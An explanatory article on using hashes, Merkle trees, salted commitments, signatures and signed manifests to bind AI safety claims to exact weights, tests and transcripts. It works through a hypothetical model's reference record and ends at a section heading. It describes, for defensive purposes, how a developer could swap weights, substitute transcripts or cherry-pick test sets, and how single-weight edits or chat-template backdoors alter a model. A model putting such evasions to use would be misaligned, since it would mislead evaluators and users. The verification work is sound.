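# Using hashes and Merkle trees to tie AI safety claims to the exact models they describe

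## Hashes, Merkle trees and content addresses

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's capabilities, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. Suppose a card reports that a named model refused 97% of requests for help with dangerous chemistry. The name does not identify the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, stored in files. The company may have a dozen versions of those files in the weeks before a release. Most outsiders send questions to the finished model through an endpoint, which is a network address and model name, and cannot see which weights produce the answers. They usually cannot see the test questions or the scoring code either. So a reader of the card cannot tell which files the company tested, or whether it uses the same files to serve users today.

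Cryptographic hashes partly solve this problem. A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from data, and it changes if any bit of the data changes. If a company printed the hash of each artifact in its system card, anyone who later obtained a file could check whether it was the one the card described. An artifact here is any file or set of files on which a safety claim depends, such as weights, a test set, evaluation code or transcripts. Programmers have used hashes this way for decades to check software downloads.

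### What a hash guarantees

SHA-256 is the most common hash function today. It turns an input of practically any size, from one letter to a terabyte of weights, into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba. The hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, and no one could tell from the two hashes that the inputs were nearly the same.

There are far more possible files than 256-bit values, so different files with the same hash must exist. The security of a hash function H rests on nobody being able to find them, and cryptographers split that requirement into three properties:

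- *Preimage resistance*: given only a hash h, nobody can feasibly find an input x with H(x) = h.
- *Second-preimage resistance*: given an input x, nobody can feasibly find a different input x′ with H(x′) = H(x).
- *Collision resistance*: nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same hash, the definition that Alamgir, Nejati and Bright (2024), in *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT*, also use.

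Collision resistance is the hardest property to provide because the attacker can choose both inputs, as Bonner (2026) points out in the mailing-list post *Openssl 3.5 FIPS and SHA-1*. For a 256-bit hash, trying random inputs should take about $2^{256}$ attempts to find a preimage but only about $2^{128}$ to find a collision.

Which of these properties a safety claim needs depends on whom the reader distrusts. If the developer is honest and the reader is worried about a stranger swapping the weights on a download site, second-preimage resistance is enough, because the stranger has to match an existing hash. A reader who distrusts the developer needs collision resistance, because without it the developer could prepare two sets of weights with the same hash before the evaluation, give the well-behaved set to the evaluators and release the other.

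Even a perfect hash function identifies only bytes. Converting weights to another file format can change the hash without changing any of the numbers, so different hashes do not prove that two models behave differently. A matching hash shows that a file is the one in the report, but it does not show that the model is safe or that the test was good.

### SHA-1 and SHA-256

Git, the program most software projects use to record versions of their files, was built on SHA-1, a 160-bit hash function whose collision resistance has since failed. The US standards institute NIST specified SHA-1 in 1995. In 2005 cryptographers announced a serious attack on its collision resistance, according to NIST's (2022) plan to end all use of the function by December 31, 2030. The attack remained theoretical until February 2017, when researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google published two different PDF files with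 the same SHA-1 hash.

Those two PDFs did not collide inside Git, because Git adds a short header to a file before hashing it. The header offered little protection, since an attacker willing to repeat the computation could have accounted for it. The attacker could then submit a harmless file for review, get it approved, and later serve a harmful file with the same hash, and every record in the project would still appear to match. Git's developers soon switched to a version of SHA-1 that detects the known attack. Existing files were not an urgent concern, because nobody had found a practical second-preimage attack, but SHA-1 no longer had the collision resistance Git needed. Git's documentation lists collision and second-preimage resistance as requirements for the replacement, and the project picked SHA-256 in late 2018.

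Git's move from SHA-1 to SHA-256 is still unfinished eight years later. SHA-256 is to become the default for new repositories (a project's files plus their history) in Git 3.0, but Git's list of coming changes gives no release date for that version. DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the Horizon*, a software vendor's guide, describes SHA-1 as still the default in September 2026 and attributes the delay more to the surrounding services than to Git itself. GitHub, the largest host of repositories, did not yet support ones that use SHA-256. Replacing the hash function in a system for safety reports would probably take about as long.

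SHA-256 mixes its input in 64 steps, and cryptanalysts measure progress by attacking versions with fewer. The record for collision attacks stood at 31 steps from 2013 until *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised it to 37. That attack was theoretical, but *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought practical collisions to 35 steps. In June, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the 36-step attack to $2^{58.1}$ operations, which is within reach of real computers, and gave the first attack on 38 steps, which takes $2^{104.3}$ operations.

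Two more steps multiply the computation required by roughly 80 trillion, and the 39-step method in the paper's title works on SHA-512, a related function with a longer output, but fails on SHA-256. The best collision attack still falls 26 steps short of the full SHA-256. In October the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda still judged the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256, to be fine and told developers to avoid SHA-1 (Valsorda (2026), in *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers*). SHA-256 is therefore a sound choice for identifying model files now. Since the record advanced seven steps in half a year after twelve years without change, it would be prudent to write the name of the hash function beside every hash, so that someone can recompute the hashes with a successor while the old ones are still trustworthy.

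### Building a Merkle tree

A safety report depends on many files, some of which its author may want to keep private. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle patented in 1979, lets the author cover all the files with one hash and still show only some of them. Each node in the tree is the hash of the nodes below it, so changing any of the data at the bottom changes the root hash at the top.

Take a test set of four questions, $d_1$ to $d_4$. Each question gets a leaf hash, and each pair of neighbouring hashes gets a parent:

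$$\text{leaf}_i = H(\texttt{00} \,\|\, d_i) \qquad\qquad \text{parent} = H(\texttt{01} \,\|\, \text{left} \,\|\, \text{right})$$

The sign ‖ means "followed by", and 00 and 01 are single bytes that mark the level. Four leaves give two parents, and applying the same formula to them gives the root.

Nobody computes SHA-256 by hand, but a toy function with small numbers has the same structure. Let each question be a number. For a leaf, multiply the number by 7, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 101. For a parent, take 13 times the left child plus 29 times the right child plus 5, and again keep the remainder after division by 101. The questions 12, 40, 55 and 90 then produce this tree:

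```
root                   15
                  /          \
parents         51            75
               /  \          /  \
leaf hashes  87    81      85    27
              |     |       |     |
questions    12    40      55    90
```

The left parent, for example, is 13 × 87 + 29 × 81 + 5 = 3485, which leaves 51 after division by 101.

Suppose the developer published only the root, 15, before the evaluation, and now wants to convince an auditor that question 55 was in the test set without showing the other three. It hands over the question and an inclusion proof, the short list of hashes that the auditor needs to climb from the question to the root. Here the list holds 27, to go on the right, and then 51, to go on the left. The auditor does the rest:

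1. The question 55 gives the leaf hash 85.
2. The pair 85 and 27 gives the parent 75.
3. The pair 51 and 75 gives 15, which matches the published root.

If the developer had changed the question to 56 after the fact, the same steps would have ended at 28 and the check would have failed. But an inclusion proof is only as strong as its hash function. With the toy function, a question with the number 156 has the same leaf hash as 55, which is 85, so it also passes the check.

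The proof needs one hash per level, so its length grows with the logarithm of the number of leaves. A test set of about a million questions needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The proof shows that a question belongs under the root, but it gives the auditor no information about the quality of the hidden questions.

The marker bytes 00 and 01 distinguish the input to a leaf hash from the input to a parent hash. Without them, a leaf hash would be $H(d)$ and a parent $H(\text{left} \,\|\, \text{right})$, so an attacker could join the first two leaf hashes and present the resulting 64 bytes as a question. The hash of that fake question would equal the left parent. Doing the same on the right side would produce a test set of two items with the same root hash as the real set of four. The fake items would be meaningless, but they would pass an automatic check, so the root would no longer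 fix even the number of questions. With the markers, no leaf can pass for a parent unless someone finds a collision. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs that record website certificates, uses the same two bytes for this purpose.

A related problem arises when a program hashes several things at once, such as a filename and the file's contents, which Valsorda warns is subtler than it sounds. If the program just joins the two, a file named "ab" containing "c" gets the same hash as a file named "a" containing "bc". The parent formula above avoids this because SHA-256 hashes all have the same length, so it is always clear where the left one ends. Filenames vary in length, so the program has to mark the boundary some other way.

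### Git: fixed hashes and movable names

Git applies the same idea to a whole project. It stores each file's contents as an object named by its hash. A folder is also an object, which lists the name and hash of each file and subfolder inside. A commit, Git's record of one saved version, contains the hash of the top folder, the hash of the previous commit, the author, the date and a message, and it has its own hash. Git hashes each object together with a header that gives the object's type and length, which serves the same purpose as the 00 and 01 bytes.

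If someone changes one line of an evaluation script, the script gets a new hash. So does the folder that lists it, then every folder above that one, then the commit. Untouched files keep their old hashes, and Git stores them only once. Because each commit contains the hash of the one before, a single commit hash fixes the project's entire history up to that point. (Strictly, this makes a graph and not a tree, as two folders may point to the same file.)

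People usually use branch names such as "main" instead of typing commit hashes. Git stores one commit hash for each branch name and replaces it whenever someone adds a commit to the branch. If an evaluator writes "we used the code on main", a reader who looks later may therefore find different code. Citing the commit hash avoids this problem because the hash always identifies the same set of files. Git's tags, which projects use for version numbers like "v1.0", can also change, since a person with the right permissions can delete a tag and create it again on a different commit.

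The company that runs an endpoint can change which model a name refers to, just as a Git branch can be moved to a different commit. Users of a hosted model typically can't look up a hash or similar identifier for the current model, as Git users can for the commit a branch points to.

### IPFS: addresses computed from content

A web address gives a location, and the owner of that location can replace the file stored there. The InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), a file-sharing network that Juan Benet and Protocol Labs launched in 2015, instead uses content addresses, which are names computed from the data itself. Anyone who has the data can serve it, and downloaders do not need to trust them, because a program can hash what arrives and compare the result with the address.

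When adding a large file, IPFS software splits it into pieces, hashes each piece, and builds a Merkle structure over the hashes. The file's address contains the root hash and short codes for the hash function and data format, so old addresses remain unambiguous if the hash function changes.

The root depends on where the software cuts the file, so two people can add the same model weights to IPFS with different settings and get different addresses. A one-gibibyte file, for example, yields 4,096 pieces at 256 kibibytes each or 1,024 pieces at one mebibyte each, and the two sets of pieces have different hashes and different roots. Different addresses therefore do not prove that two files differ, although matching addresses do show that they are identical. The simplest fix is to publish the SHA-256 hash of the whole file beside the IPFS address. Recording the settings also works, provided that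 later software still supports them.

A content address identifies a file but does not keep it available. If everyone who holds the weights takes them offline, nobody can fetch them. IPFS also has a scheme called IPNS, which lets publishers use a stable name for changing content. Citing an IPNS name has the same problem as citing a branch name, because the content it points to can change.

### Signatures, timestamps and commitments

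A hash identifies the exact bytes a statement is about. It does not show who made the statement or when, and anyone with a copy of the file, including an impostor, can compute the same hash.

A developer can use a digital signature to show that it vouches for a hash. It computes the signature over the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that hash. The signature does not make the statement true, and readers can attribute it to the developer only if they have good reason to believe that the key belongs to the developer.

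Events in early December 2026 raised doubts about some widely used signature schemes. On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA's guidance tells operators to remove several older methods, including some widely used for signing software, but does not say that anyone has broken them. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, the basis of the common signature schemes ECDSA P-256 and Ed25519, are likely broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026), the two companies confirmed on December 5 that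 their researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography now in use while testing unreleased models. The companies are withholding their methods. NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards, which include a signature scheme, ML-DSA.

The examples in the NSA's list, as Valsorda quotes it, are all public-key methods, and SHA-256 is not among them. This suggests that the danger is to signatures rather than hashes, but the details are secret, so this is an inference. If it is correct, a hash that a developer signed with Ed25519 last year still identifies the same weights. The signature is now weaker evidence that the developer signed the hash, but the developer can fix this by signing the same hash again with ML-DSA.

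A timestamp is a record, made by someone other than the author, that a hash existed by a certain date. The file itself may be much older. One way to get a timestamp is to enter the signed statement in a transparency log, a public, append-only list that anyone can check for later changes. An early timestamp also protects old signatures if their signature scheme is later broken, because it can show that a signature existed before anyone could forge it. This works only if the timestamp does not rely on the same broken scheme.

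A commitment fixes data that the author wants to keep secret for now. A plain hash is often a poor commitment, because anyone who can guess the data can hash the guess and compare. A test question such as "How is sarin made?" would fall to a list of likely questions in seconds. The usual construction adds a long random value r:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

The developer publishes c and keeps both r and the data m. When it later reveals them, anyone can recompute c. The random value stops others from working out the data by hashing guesses, and collision resistance stops the developer from revealing different data than it committed to. In the test set above, each question would need its own random value inside its leaf, or the hashes in an inclusion proof could expose the neighbouring questions. No hash function prevents a developer from committing to ten test sets and revealing only the one with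 the best score. Readers can catch this only if all ten commitments are public.

These tools apply to files and statements about files, but none shows which weights a remote server has loaded. Attestation addresses this with a chip-signed report that gives the hash of the software the chip started. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, it can show that weights with a given commitment produced a given answer.

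## A reference tree for one safety report, built step by step

Suppose a developer has trained a model named Tern with 70 billion weights. The weights take up 140 GB at two bytes each, and the developer splits them into 28 files, or shards, of 5 GB each. The system card contains one safety claim: "Tern refuses 97% of requests in test set T." T contains 1,000 requests for dangerous help, and Tern refused 970 of them.

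Tern is invented, but readers of real reports face the same difficulty. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues observe in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) that users have to take model cards at face value, because nothing prevents the publisher from lying in one. A reference tree would not prevent lying either, but it would commit the developer to the exact files behind the claim.

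### The files behind the claim

The refusal rate depends on much more than the weights. Tern's tree covers twelve artifacts:

| Artifact | What it holds | How it affects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Weight shards | 28 files, 140 GB | Another version of the weights may refuse less often |
| Tokenizer | Rules that split text into the numbered pieces a model reads | Different pieces give the model different input |
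| Configuration | Number of layers and similar settings | The weights do not form a working model without it |
| Inference code | The program that runs the model | Bugs and shortcuts here change answers |
| System prompt | Instructions placed before every conversation | One added line can raise the refusal rate |
| Safeguard settings | Filters, classifiers and their thresholds | A filter may do the refusing instead of the model |
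| Test set T | 1,000 requests | Blunter requests are easier to refuse |
| Scoring code | The program that decides what counts as a refusal | A loose definition raises the rate |
| Sampling settings | Randomness, random seed, length limit | The same request can get different answers |
| Transcripts | Tern's full answer to each request | The evidence for the scores |
| Scores | 1,000 marks, refused or not | The 97% is a count of these |
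| Report text | The system card | The wording of the claim |

The safeguard settings need their own entry because a developer can offer the same weights with different safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a similar list for companies that take in models from outside. It ties each claim about a model to the model's hash, so that nobody can move the claim to another file. Most entries concern how the model was made (training data, training code, software libraries, random seeds, hardware) or whether it is safe to load. Tests get only a short summary with a hash. The paper is a plan for a system and reports no results.

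The record for a refusal rate needs far more detail about the test, but it can omit the training data, which no longer affect the model's answers once the weights are fixed. If Tern's developer also claimed to have removed weapons research from the training data, that claim would need its own record, with hashes of the data.

### The record

The developer writes the twelve hashes into a short text file. The hashes here are made up and cut to eight characters:

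```
record              Tern claim 1, version 1
hash function       SHA-256
previous record     none
claim               Tern refuses 97% of requests in test set T

* weights root        a41f09c2   28 shards
* tokenizer           5be7d310
* configuration       c09a6e4f
* inference code      17d2b8a5
* system prompt       e83c5170   salted
* safeguard settings  6f4ab92d   salted
* test set root       d5107ce8   1,000 salted requests
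* scoring code        30be91f6
* sampling settings   9c62d7a4
* transcripts root    b7f8043e   1,000 salted answers
* scores              42e5ac19
  report text         f01d9b63
```

The asterisks mark the eleven hashes that the claim cites, and the developer prints those eleven beside the claim in the system card. ("Salted" means hashed together with a secret random value, as in a commitment.)

This record works like a folder in Git, and its hash is the root hash of the reference tree. The developer signs the root hash and enters it in a transparency log.

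Citing separate hashes is more useful than citing only the root hash, though it makes the record longer. If the developer later publishes a claim about cyberattacks, the new record can repeat the hashes for the weights and tokenizer and give a new one for the test set. A reader comparing the two records can see that both tests concern the same weights, and whether the developer changed the system prompt between them.

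### Thirty-four million leaves

Two of the entries deserve a closer look, because each is the root of a large tree of its own:

```
root hash = hash of the record
  record
    weights root
      28 shard roots              5 levels
        34 million 4 KB blocks   21 levels
    test set root
      1,000 salted requests      10 levels
    ten other hashes
```

For the weights, the developer cuts each shard into blocks of 4 KB (4,096 bytes) and hashes every block. A 5 GB shard gives 1,220,704 blocks, the last of them mostly empty, so 28 shards give about 34.2 million leaves. Each level of a binary tree can hold twice as many nodes as the level above, and

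$$2^{25} \approx 33.6 \text{ million} \;<\; 34.2 \text{ million} \;<\; 2^{26} \approx 67.1 \text{ million}$$

so the tree needs 26 levels. An inclusion proof for one block is 26 hashes long, or 832 bytes. An auditor with the weights root can check a 4 KB block with those 832 bytes and never touch the other 140 GB.

Twenty-eight is not a power of two, so the tree is slightly lopsided, and everyone has to make it lopsided in the same way. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the specification for version 2 of Certificate Transparency, gives a rule for this. The largest power of two smaller than the total goes on the left, the rest goes on the right, and each side is split again by the same rule. Tern's first 16 shards go left and the other 12 go right, and those 12 split into 8 and 4. Blocks in the last four shards need at most 25 hashes.

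Some programs instead copy the last node whenever a level has an odd number of nodes. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in a scheme for pricing training data. The rule is riskier because the root would not fix the size of the test. Tern's test set of 1,000 requests would have the same root as a set of 1,008 in which the last eight requests appear twice.

A tree does not have to be binary. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page describes a hash tree that a computer uses to check each 4 KB disk block when reading it. Each node holds 128 hashes instead of two. With nodes this size, Tern's weights would need only four levels and about 1.1 GB of stored hashes, compared with 2.2 GB for the full binary tree, but a proof would grow to 16 KB. The documentation also warns that the root hash has to come from a source the user already trusts, which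 is true of Tern's root hash too.

Someone who has downloaded all of Tern may as well hash all of it. Blocks help an auditor who visits the developer's data centre and has time to check only a sample against the weights root. But a sample easily misses a small change. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, give the standard formula for the chance that k random blocks out of N include at least one of m altered blocks:

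$$P = 1 - \binom{N-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

If someone has altered 1,000 of Tern's blocks, checking a sample of 10,000 has about a 25% chance of catching the change. If only one block is different, the chance is 0.03%. Changing very few blocks may be enough to do harm. Liu and Tsai got a small model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly editing the weights for a single token (one of the pieces of text a model reads). They recommend checking everything wherever possible.

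### Why a report cannot cite itself

The report text is the only artifact without an asterisk, because a report cannot in practice contain its own hash. Pasting the hash into the text changes the text, so the hash no longer matches. In principle some version of the text does contain its own hash, but finding it would take around $2^{256}$ attempts.

The same problem exists on sites that host models. Hugging Face, the largest, keeps each model in a Git repository, usually with the model card beside the weights. A commit hash covers both. If the developer edits the card to cite the current commit, the edit creates a new commit with a new hash, so the card cites the previous version. Tern's card avoids this by citing the weights root, which depends only on the 28 shards. The developer can fix typos in the card without breaking its link to the weights.

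More generally, a file can contain only the hashes of files finished before it. Tern's developer therefore has to work in a fixed order: finish the weights and settings, run the test, save the transcripts and scores, write the report with its eleven hashes, write the record, then sign the root hash and log it. The log's receipt comes last, so it can't go inside the record.

Certificate Transparency faced the same problem. A website certificate may have to carry a log's signed timestamp, but the log can only timestamp a certificate that exists. Laurie and colleagues describe the solution, in which the log signs a "precertificate", the planned certificate without the field for the log's data. The issuer then puts the timestamp into the final certificate, and anyone checking the timestamp leaves that field out again.

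A safety report could have a blank field of this kind, and readers would then need one file instead of two. The drawback is that every checking program would have to leave out precisely the same bytes. A separate record is simpler for people and programs alike.­

### Correcting the claim

Two months later, the developer finds that 12 of the 970 refusals were empty answers from a server that had timed out. The scoring code had counted them as refusals. The correct figure is 958 out of 1,000, or 95.8%.

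The developer leaves the old record alone and publishes a second one:

```
record              Tern claim 1, version 2
previous record     (root hash of version 1)
claim               Tern refuses 95.8% of requests in test set T
reason              12 empty answers counted as refusals

changed             scoring code, scores, report text
unchanged           the nine other hashes
```

A reader can check the last two lines by comparing the two records. The transcripts root is the same in both, so the developer re-scored the old answers rather than rerunning the test on a better model.

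Version 1 was finished first and cannot refer to version 2, so someone who has only the old record cannot tell from it that the figure is wrong and has to check the log. They also need evidence that records have been added to the log without any being deleted or altered, and Laurie and colleagues define a consistency proof for this purpose.

Suppose the log held four records and had root k when a reader last checked it, and it now holds seven. The tree rule puts the four old records on the left and the three new ones on the right, so the log's operator only has to supply one hash, the root l of the right side. The reader computes $H(\texttt{01} \,\|\, k \,\|\, l)$ and compares it with the log's new root. If the operator had altered one of the four old records, the left side would no longer hash to k and the check would fail. The proof stays short as the log grows, with at most 21 hashes for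 a million records.

Laurie and colleagues also point out that a dishonest log operator can show different people different versions of the log, and each version can pass this check. Readers can detect this only by comparing the roots they each received.

### Same numbers, different bytes

Suppose a user downloads Tern and saves it again as 14 shards of 10 GB. As with a change of file format, the weights and the model's answers stay the same, but every file hash changes, so the weights root no longer matches.

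*TAO* (2025), a scheme for checking neural network computations, hashes tensors instead of files. A tensor is a named array of weights, such as the matrix for one layer. The scheme sorts the tensors by name and hashes each one's raw bytes together with its number type, shape and memory layout, so the result does not depend on how the weights are divided into files. Tern's developer could add a tensor root to the record beside the weights root, and I expect it would prevent many false alarms. It would still fail to match if a converter renamed the tensors or rearranged the numbers inside them.

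Even tensor hashes can differ when all the numbers are equal. Liu and Tsai converted the same models on two kinds of processor and found one tensor in which blocks of zeros had different bytes, although each number was equal. Xu and colleagues round the parameters of a very small statistical model to eight decimal places before hashing it, so that tiny computing differences don't change the hash. But two models that differ only in the ninth decimal can then share a hash, and a tiny difference can still change the hash if a number is near a rounding boundary.

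Text has the same problem, because a stray space gives a test request a new hash without changing its meaning. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) raises this drawback about hashing training data. The developer should finalize the exact bytes of each request before the test and keep them.

Quantization goes further and replaces the weights with less precise ones. Many people who run open models on their own computers use quantized files, often made by someone other than the developer. Whoever made the quantized file can sign it, but the signature does not show that the file came from Tern's weights. The only way to show that is to repeat the quantization and get the same bytes.

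Liu and Tsai tested how often outsiders could do this. They examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models, and none recorded the software build that produced the files. They then tried to reproduce eight files from four fairly well-documented repositories. The published information alone was enough to reproduce only one. After they added the precision chosen for each tensor and one compiler setting, they reproduced seven of the eight on an ordinary x86 computer. They could not recompute the calibration statistics, which guide the rounding, even from the same text, so a record has to include the hash of the statistics themselves.

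A 4-bit version of Tern would therefore need a new record. It should include the original weights root, the recipe for each tensor, the calibration file, the software build and the hash of the result. This record would show that the 4-bit model came from the original, but the developer would have to run the test again to show that it also refuses 97% of the requests in T.

A hash also doesn't measure how different two files are. Liu and Tsai quantized one model with two compiler settings and got different bytes but almost identical scores on a standard measure of text prediction, 10.750 and 10.744. Their edit to a single token's weights reversed an answer, but it would produce the same kind of hash mismatch. Determining whether one model descends from another requires statistical methods. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), for example, computes a score from patterns that training leaves in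 the weights and that remain after common kinds of further training.

### Keeping parts of the tree secret

Tern's developer is happy to publish the scoring code and the scores. It wants to keep the test requests secret, because they describe dangerous things and because future models could train on them. It would also rather not publish the safeguard settings, because they would help attackers.

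Plain hashes would not keep all of this secret, because outsiders can guess short settings as easily as likely test questions. If the safeguard settings consist only of the threshold at which a classifier blocks an answer, written as a number from 0.00 to 1.00, outsiders have only 101 files to try. The transcripts would leak too, because models often refuse in the same stock sentence.

The developer therefore salts each item $d_i$ before hashing:

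$$\text{leaf}_i = \text{SHA-256}(\texttt{00} \,\|\, r_i \,\|\, d_i)$$

The salt $r_i$ is 16 random bytes (128 bits), so someone who guesses a request word for word still faces $2^{128}$ possible salts. For a single file, such as the system prompt, the developer leaves out the 00.

Each leaf is then a small commitment. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) calls the secrecy the salt provides "hiding" and the protection against a later swap of the data "binding".

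*RFC 9901* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell), an internet standard for digital credentials, uses the same construction to let people prove their date of birth without showing their address. It recommends salts of 128 random bits and requires a new salt for every item. If Tern's developer used one salt for the whole test set, it would have to reveal that salt with the first request it opened, and outsiders could then test guesses about the other 999. The standard also allows decoy hashes, which have no data behind them, to hide the number of items when that number is sensitive. Tern's report already gives the size of T, but decoys could hide how many safeguard rules there are.

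The salt has to stay secret to do all this. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed publishing dangerous test questions with hashed answers, so that anyone could check an answer without being shown the correct one. Checkers need the salt, so Bricman used the question itself. A public salt stops an attacker from preparing one table of hashes for all questions, but the attacker can still guess at a single answer, and would find the answer to a yes-or-no question at once. To slow this guessing, Bricman chose a hash function that deliberately takes about a minute per guess. One processor core could still test a list of 1,000 candidate chemicals in less than 17 hours.

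To reveal only request 412, the developer gives an auditor the request, its salt and an inclusion proof of ten hashes, or 320 bytes. The auditor computes the leaf, combines it with the ten hashes in turn, and checks that the result matches the test set root in the record. The developer then opens answer 412 from the transcripts in the same way, and the auditor compares the answer with mark 412 in the public scores.

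The developer must keep all the salts for as long as it may need to open the items. Without a salt, it cannot prove what a leaf contained, and outsiders could not tell whether it lost the salt by accident, destroyed it on purpose, or only claims to have lost it.

The weights root has no salt, because nobody can guess 70 billion numbers and readers need to see when two records cite the same weights. A small drawback is that anyone who obtains a leaked copy of Tern can confirm that it is genuine. Also, if Tern were a light fine-tune of a public model, the unsalted hashes in an inclusion proof could show which parts the developer had left unchanged.

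### Checking the claim when the weights are public

A reader who can download Tern can check the claim in this order:

1. Hash the record and compare the result with the signed root hash in the log. If they differ, the reader has the wrong record or an altered one, and should find the right one before going on.
2. Search the log for a later record that points to this one. If there is one, the developer has corrected the claim and the old figure no longer stands.
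3. Compute the weights root from the downloaded shards. A mismatch can mean a damaged download, another version, a converted copy or tampering. If the tensor root still matches, someone has only repackaged the model. Otherwise, the claim is not about these weights.
4. Hash the tokenizer, configuration and inference code. If one of them differs, the model may behave differently even with the right weights. Liu and Tsai cite attacks that hide a backdoor in the chat template, a small file that formats the conversation, and leave the weights alone.
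5. Hash the test set, scoring code, transcripts and scores, with their salts where needed, and run the scoring code on the transcripts. A hash mismatch means that the evidence is not the evidence behind the claim. If the hashes match but the count is not 970, the claim is wrong on the developer's own evidence.
6. Run the test again with the recorded settings.

The final check, the rerun, matters most because the tree lists the weights and the transcripts but doesn't show that those weights produced those transcripts. A developer could put correct hashes of Tern's weights next to transcripts from a more cautious model, and every earlier check would pass.

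The rerun will rarely give exactly the same answers, because sampling is random and processors round differently, but the rate should be close. With 1,000 requests, chance alone will seldom change it by more than about 1.5 percentage points between two runs. A result of 96% would be unremarkable, but 85% would mean that the record leaves out something important, such as a filter, or that the transcripts came from another model.

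To check the test, the reader needs the requests, which the developer may show only to selected auditors if the topic is dangerous. Everyone else can check the record and the model files but has to rely on the auditors for the test. Users who download the weights may be running Tern without the safeguards that the developer tested.

### Checking the claim when the weights are secret

If Tern is available only through an endpoint, outsiders cannot hash the weights or rerun the test on files they know to be the right ones. They can still do the following:

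1. Check the record, its signature and any later corrections in the log, and look at the date. If the developer logged the record only after announcing the result, it had time to choose files that fit.
2. Compare the weights root with the one in every other document about Tern, such as an outside evaluator's report. If the roots differ, the documents are about different files, and the developer should explain why. If they match, the documents at least refer to the same weights.
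3. Pick requests at random and ask the developer to open them along with their answers. If a proof fails, the developer has changed the item since publication or has lost track of its own files. A refusal to open an item should count as a failure too.
4. Look for evidence from someone other than the developer that the weights root belongs to the model that took the test or answers users today. Without it, readers have only the developer's word on both points.
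5. If the weights ever become available, compute their root. A mismatch would mean that these are not the files in the record, unless someone has repackaged them, so the developer should keep the original shards.

In the third check, the outsider should pick the requests, and should do so after the developer has published the root. If the developer picked them, it could open the 60 most favorable ones. If the developer had wrongly marked 50 of the 1,000 answers as refusals, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time.

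Such a sample can expose false scores, but it gives no information about the weights. An outsider can't tell whether a41f09c2 is the start of the hash of Tern, of an earlier and more cautious version, or of unrelated files. It might also be part of a random string with no file behind it. Querying the endpoint does not settle this, since nobody can compute a hash of the weights from a model's answers.

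Zero-knowledge proofs of benchmark results are stronger evidence, but they have a similar gap. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes these proofs for models with secret weights. A proof shows that the developer has some set of weights that achieves the score. To show that users are getting those weights, the scheme has to check the weight hash again each time the model produces an answer.

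Publishing the hash stops the developer from choosing the file later. If a court, a regulator or a third party that holds a copy in escrow asks for the tested weights, only files with that hash will pass. A developer that expects such an inspection has a good reason to publish the right hash, but one that expects the weights to stay secret forever risks little by publishing a false one.

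## OpenSSF Model Signing: signed manifests for downloadable models

Tern's reference tree is hypothetical, but developers can already publish part of one with free software. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Google, NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and others worked on it, and the program that implements it reached version 1.0 in April 2025. The program writes a manifest that lists each of a model's files with its hash, and the publisher signs the whole list with a single signature.

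### From a folder of files to one signature

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the program on Granite 3.2 2B, a small model from IBM. The process has five steps:

1. The program hashes every file in the model's folder, with SHA-256 or a similar function called BLAKE2.
2. It writes the manifest as an in-toto statement, an existing format for signed records about software.
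3. The publisher signs the statement, and the program puts the statement and signature into one "envelope", so that nobody has to keep two files together.
4. The program adds whatever a stranger needs to check the signature, such as the publisher's certificate. It saves the result, a Sigstore bundle, as a small file called model.sig.
5. A user who downloads the model runs the program again. It checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares the hashes with the manifest.

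For Tern, the bundle would look roughly like this:

```
model.sig (Sigstore bundle)
  certificate and log receipt
  envelope
    signature
    in-toto statement
      shard 1          3f8a61c0
      ...
      shard 28         c7029be4
      tokenizer        5be7d310
      configuration    c09a6e4f
```

After signing Granite, Red Hat deleted the model's configuration file and reran the check, which failed with the message "Signature mismatch". If the publisher had signed each file separately, the remaining files would all have passed. Someone could also have combined the weights of one release with the configuration of another, and every file would still have passed.

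The manifest for an ordinary model folder covers three of Tern's twelve artifacts: the weights, the tokenizer and the configuration. It often covers the report text too, because many developers keep the model card in the same folder. The system prompt, safeguard settings, test set and transcripts are usually stored elsewhere.

### The transparency log and split-view attacks

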